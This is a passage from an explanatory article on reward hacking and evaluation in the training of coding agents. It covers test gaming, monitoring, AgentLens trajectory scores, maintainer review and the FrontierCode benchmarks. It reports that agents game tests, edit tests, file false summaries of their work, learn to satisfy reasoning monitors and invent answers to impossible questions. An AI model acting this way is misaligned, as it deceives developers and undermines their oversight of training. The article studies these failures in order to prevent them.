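In a comparison run where the scorer couldn't see the model's reasoning, mentions of gaming stayed roughly constant throughout training, so the scorer's access to the reasoning was fairly clearly the cause. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the episode to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

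Reasoning can be uninformative even without this pressure. *Why Do Models Task Game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek v4 Pro, finds that models often misreport their work without any sign of planned deception. The reasoning just before a false account may contain only a remark that it is time to summarise the work. A developer should therefore compare the agent's final summary with the commands it ran. If the summary claims that all 60 old tests passed, the record should contain a command that ran them.

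### Preventing it

The most dependable measure is to remove the opportunity for gaming. Prime Intellect and Reflection do this by keeping the grading out of the agent's reach. If the grader also restores its own copies of the tests, the agent gains nothing by editing them. These defences work even if nobody recognises the gaming, but they block only the routes that the developer has thought of. To find other routes before training starts, developers can have people or agents attack each environment, much as Ye and colleagues had an agent search CodeMidas for leftover solutions.

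Some gaming will get through anyway. Qi, Wright and colleagues warn that it is very hard to eliminate from large reinforcement learning runs and will probably get harder as models improve. They recommend monitoring training records as well as attacking the environments before training.

When monitoring finds gaming, developers can repair the environment and withhold the reward for that run. Withholding the reward may not stop the gaming, however. In Anthropic's 2024 experiments, retraining a model not to game simple tasks reduced its later tampering with the reward but did not eliminate it. The agent may also learn to satisfy the monitor. If a monitor reads the agent's reasoning and its verdict changes the reward, training penalises the reasoning, as Google's run did. At least one monitor should therefore have no effect on training, for the same reason that some tests should never affect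 the reward.

Another measure, inoculation prompting, is meant to keep gaming from spreading when it does occur. The instructions during training tell the model that gaming is acceptable in this setting. The idea is that a model that games with permission doesn't learn to disobey, so the habit is less likely to carry over to settings where nobody has given permission. Qi, Wright and colleagues recommend it as a backstop. The gamed patches are still incorrect, so the agent still wastes training on tasks it hasn't learned to do.

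### Passing by luck

Some runs break no rules but pass the tests through a poor process. For example, an agent might try one edit after another until the tests pass, without ever finding the cause of the bug. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how common this is. Its dataset has 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all in the OpenHands harness. The method needs at least five passing runs of a task, and 47 of the tasks had enough. Those 47 tasks had 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed.

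The system, AgentLens, works without asking a language model for its opinion:

1. Fixed rules label each command as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. The label depends on the history, so opening a file counts as exploration before the agent has edited it and as verification afterwards.
2. AgentLens merges several passing runs of the same task into a graph. Equivalent commands, such as searches for the same text with different tools, become a single point, and the graph branches where the runs went different ways. AgentLens always leaves out the run that it is about to score.
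3. It compares the run with this graph. A run scores well if it covers much of a known route and goes through the stages in a similar order.

AgentLens also scores how steadily the run moved forward:

coherence = forward moves / (forward moves + backward moves) × (1 − blind retries / all moves)

Going from exploring to editing or from editing to checking, for example, is a forward move. Going back to exploring after a check is a backward move. In the date parser task, an agent that searches, makes the wider edit at once and runs its script has two forward moves and a coherence of 1. Another agent makes the narrow edit, sees the second crash, searches the code again, makes the wider edit and reruns the script. Four of its five moves are forward, so its coherence is 0.8. Coherence makes up a quarter of the final score, so this useful detour lowers the score by five points out of 100. An occasional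 correction therefore has only a small effect on an agent's AgentLens score, while going in circles lowers it further.

Sahoo and colleagues classed 20.2% of the passing runs as ideal, 69.1% as solid and 10.7% as lucky. They sorted the 122 lucky passes by what had lowered the score:

| Main reason for the low score | Runs | Share of lucky passes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until one worked | 42 | 34% |
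| Partial fix that the tests accepted | 41 | 34% |
| Short run with no checking | 19 | 16% |
| Valid but unusual approach | 15 | 12% |
| Long, unfocused exploration | 5 | 4% |

The label "lucky" is too broad here. It includes 15 runs that took a valid but unusual approach, and 41 partial fixes that point to gaps in the tests more than to a bad route. Without these two groups, 66 runs remain, or 5.8% of all passing runs. The line between lucky and solid is also partly a convention. Sahoo and colleagues took the cutoff from a pilot study, where it best separated passing from failing runs on a somewhat different score.

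The differences between models are too large for the cutoff to explain easily. Only 0.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's passing runs were lucky, compared with 18.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 23.2% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o had the lowest pass rate of the eight models, but its passing runs had the third-highest average quality. The ranking by quality was the same on the 22 tasks that every model solved, which suggests that GPT-4o did not rank high just because it solved only easy tasks. Ten of the 47 tasks accounted for 63% of the lucky passes.

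Good and bad runs also differed in how the agent retried. When a lucky run contained blind retries, each episode wasted 11.4 steps on average, compared with 2.7 in an ideal run. Succeeding through blind retries may be tolerable when tests take seconds, but it is slow when they take an hour and dangerous when the agent's commands can't be undone.

### What AgentLens says about judging trajectories

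AgentLens shows that trajectories can be usefully compared, even though a trajectory's correctness is ill-defined, as *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* claims. It uses several successful runs as the standard, which allows for different routes. In a check on 200 steps, its labelling rules agreed with the consensus of human and AI annotators 93.8% of the time. Its scores are also somewhat related to success, since a passing run outscored a failing one in about 77% of random pairs.

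However, AgentLens takes its standard of good work from the tests. If the tests for the date parser accepted the narrow edit, runs that ended with it would enter the graph as examples of good work. AgentLens also can't assess runs on tasks that agents rarely solve, which is where a developer most wants to know whether a failed run was on the right track. It left out 13 of the 60 tasks for this reason. Grading the route in this way can add to grading the result but can't replace it.

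The choice of reference runs also affects the scores. When Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the graph for one task from ten different selections of runs, the selection accounted for 64% of the variation in scores and the order of merging for the rest. Comparing a run with its single closest passing run separated passes from failures slightly better than the merged graph did. But the graph shows where a run left the known routes and which steps it wasted.

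Sahoo and colleagues suggest using the scores to choose runs for the agent to imitate, or as rewards, but they have not yet trained a model with them. Imitation is the safer use, because rewarding resemblance to earlier successes could discourage an agent from finding a better method than any in the graph. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* reported a small gain from selecting runs by a similar score based on logs.

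### Whether a maintainer would accept the patch

An agent can pass the tests by legitimate means and still write a patch that the project's maintainers wouldn't accept. In METR's review, maintainers found about half of the passing AI patches unacceptable. The share of tasks with an acceptable patch was on average 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests.

METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from AI, which reduces the risk of bias against AI. It also asked them to rate each patch's progress towards being mergeable. Counting every patch rated above 80% as a success gave almost the same result, with scores still roughly half of those from the tests. About 85% of the human patches met that standard, so minor objections can't explain most of the gap.

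METR made the review easier for the agents by removing leftover debugging files from their patches and asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests, though a real project might have required them. But the agents could not revise a rejected patch, as a human contributor usually can, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

The comparison between models gives more reason to worry about training on tests. The share of acceptable patches barely rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. On many tasks, the earlier model failed the tests and the later one passed them with poor code. One would expect this if developers train for test results and little else, although the study has no information about how either model was trained. METR also estimates that the acceptance rate improves 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. It treats this as weak evidence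 because the difference is smaller and not statistically significant when the comparison includes only the leading model at each date.

Having maintainers review every patch is slow, so Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built their standards into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents the first version, released in June. Maintainers of open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task. Lu and colleagues report that the benchmark wrongly accepts patches 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro does. The grader combines hidden tests with a maintainer's list of criteria, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page. The criteria cover correct behaviour, regressions, clean style and the project's conventions.

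Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Its reference solutions change 67% more files on average than those in version 1.1. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores 0, and any other patch gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets. This scoring resembles the gated fraction, but the gate covers design as well as old behaviour.

The new version emphasizes thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that nobody stated but that a careful developer would infer. Suppose the date library also has a `parse_time` function that crashes on blank text in the same way, but the user reported only the crash in `parse_date`. A patch that fixes only `parse_date` passes all 64 tests, but a thorough agent would look for the same bug in nearby code and fix both functions.

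Even accepted human patches often fall short of this standard. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the patch the project merged, often because reviewers found subtle problems in the merged patch. One of those patches contained a security flaw.

The launch scores, with each model at its best setting, were:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 | Difference in points |
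|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). These percentages are average scores, not shares of mergeable patches, so they can't be compared directly with METR's results.

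According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), SWE-2 is Kimi K3 after further reinforcement learning. That training added 5.8 points on FrontierCode 1.1, and SWE-2 leads Kimi K3 by 6.2 points on the newer version, so the gain held on larger tasks with stricter reviewers. But SWE-2 ranks third of the eight models on version 1.1 and sixth on the newer version. The newer tasks are the fairer comparison, because Cognition made both the model and the benchmark and announced SWE-2 with its score on version 1.1.

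Criteria like these would make a better reward than tests alone, but for now they are more practical for checking an agent than for training it, because experts have to write them by hand. At 40 hours per task, writing criteria for a training set the size of CodeMidas would take one person over 100 years of working time.

### Submitting when unsure

A maintainer also has to read the bad patches, and, as Golubev and colleagues noted, pass-or-fail rewards encourage agents to submit them. If a patch has probability p of passing, submitting it earns p on average and giving up earns 0, so submitting is never worse, however small p is. The same is true of partial credit, as long as no patch can score below 0.

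A penalty c for a wrong patch changes the choice. Submitting now earns p − (1 − p)c on average, so it beats giving up only if:

p > c / (1 + c)

The agent should submit when its chance of being right is above 50% if the penalty is 1, or above 75% if the penalty is 3. A developer can set the penalty, c, according to how much trouble a wrong patch causes the people who review it.

The penalty can do harm early in training. An agent that solves 20% of its tasks and can't yet tell which ones would lose 0.6 points per submission on average with a penalty of 1 for each wrong one, so it may learn to give up on everything. Once all eight attempts in a group give up, they all score 0 and the agent learns nothing from the group. A penalty that starts near zero and grows as the agent improves would reduce this risk. It would still need accurate tests, because an over-strict test would discourage the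 agent from submitting correct work.

Some rewards discourage an agent from admitting that it can't solve a task. Sun and colleagues gave an empty patch a reward of −1 and a failing patch 0. This makes sense for an agent that seldom finishes, but it also penalizes the agent for honestly declining.

*Why Do Models Task Game* found that models that cheated more often on agent tasks were also more likely to invent plausible answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a command-line tool that doesn't exist. This is a correlation across models, and a third factor, such as the developer's priorities, could explain both. It still suggests an easy test, which is to include some tasks that no patch can solve and count how often the agent reports that they are unsolvable.

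### A checklist for a training run

- **Held-out tasks.** Test the agent on repositories that were not in the training set, and prefer tasks written after the model's training data ended. Old benchmarks can hide large differences. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Cognition reports 92.8% for SWE-2 and 91.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. On the newer Terminal-Bench 4, SWE-2 scores 27.3% and Fable 5.1 scores 55.8%. Sample size matters too, since a score near 50% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 points.
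- **An unfamiliar harness.** Run the same tasks with different tool names and output formats, both before and after training. If the gain disappears, the agent has mostly learned to operate one harness.
- **Pass@1 against pass@k.** Measure both before and after training, with the same k. If only pass@1 rises, the agent has become more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes. If pass@k falls, it has lost approaches that used to work.
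- **Regressions.** Run each project's full test suite, and report the share of patches that break old behaviour separately from the share that fail to add the new behaviour. A single pass rate can hide a rise in one behind a fall in the other.
- **Sampled runs.** Read passing runs as well as failing ones. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a behaviour that occurs in 4% of runs, a reader needs about 75 runs chosen at random. At 0.05%, the number is about 6,000, so software has to do the first search and people can read what it flags. Zhuo and Liu warn against two opposite mistakes in such reading: counting commands without interpreting them, and seeing a motive behind every move. A note that the agent edited a test before its first passing run is more useful than a note that it wanted to cheat.
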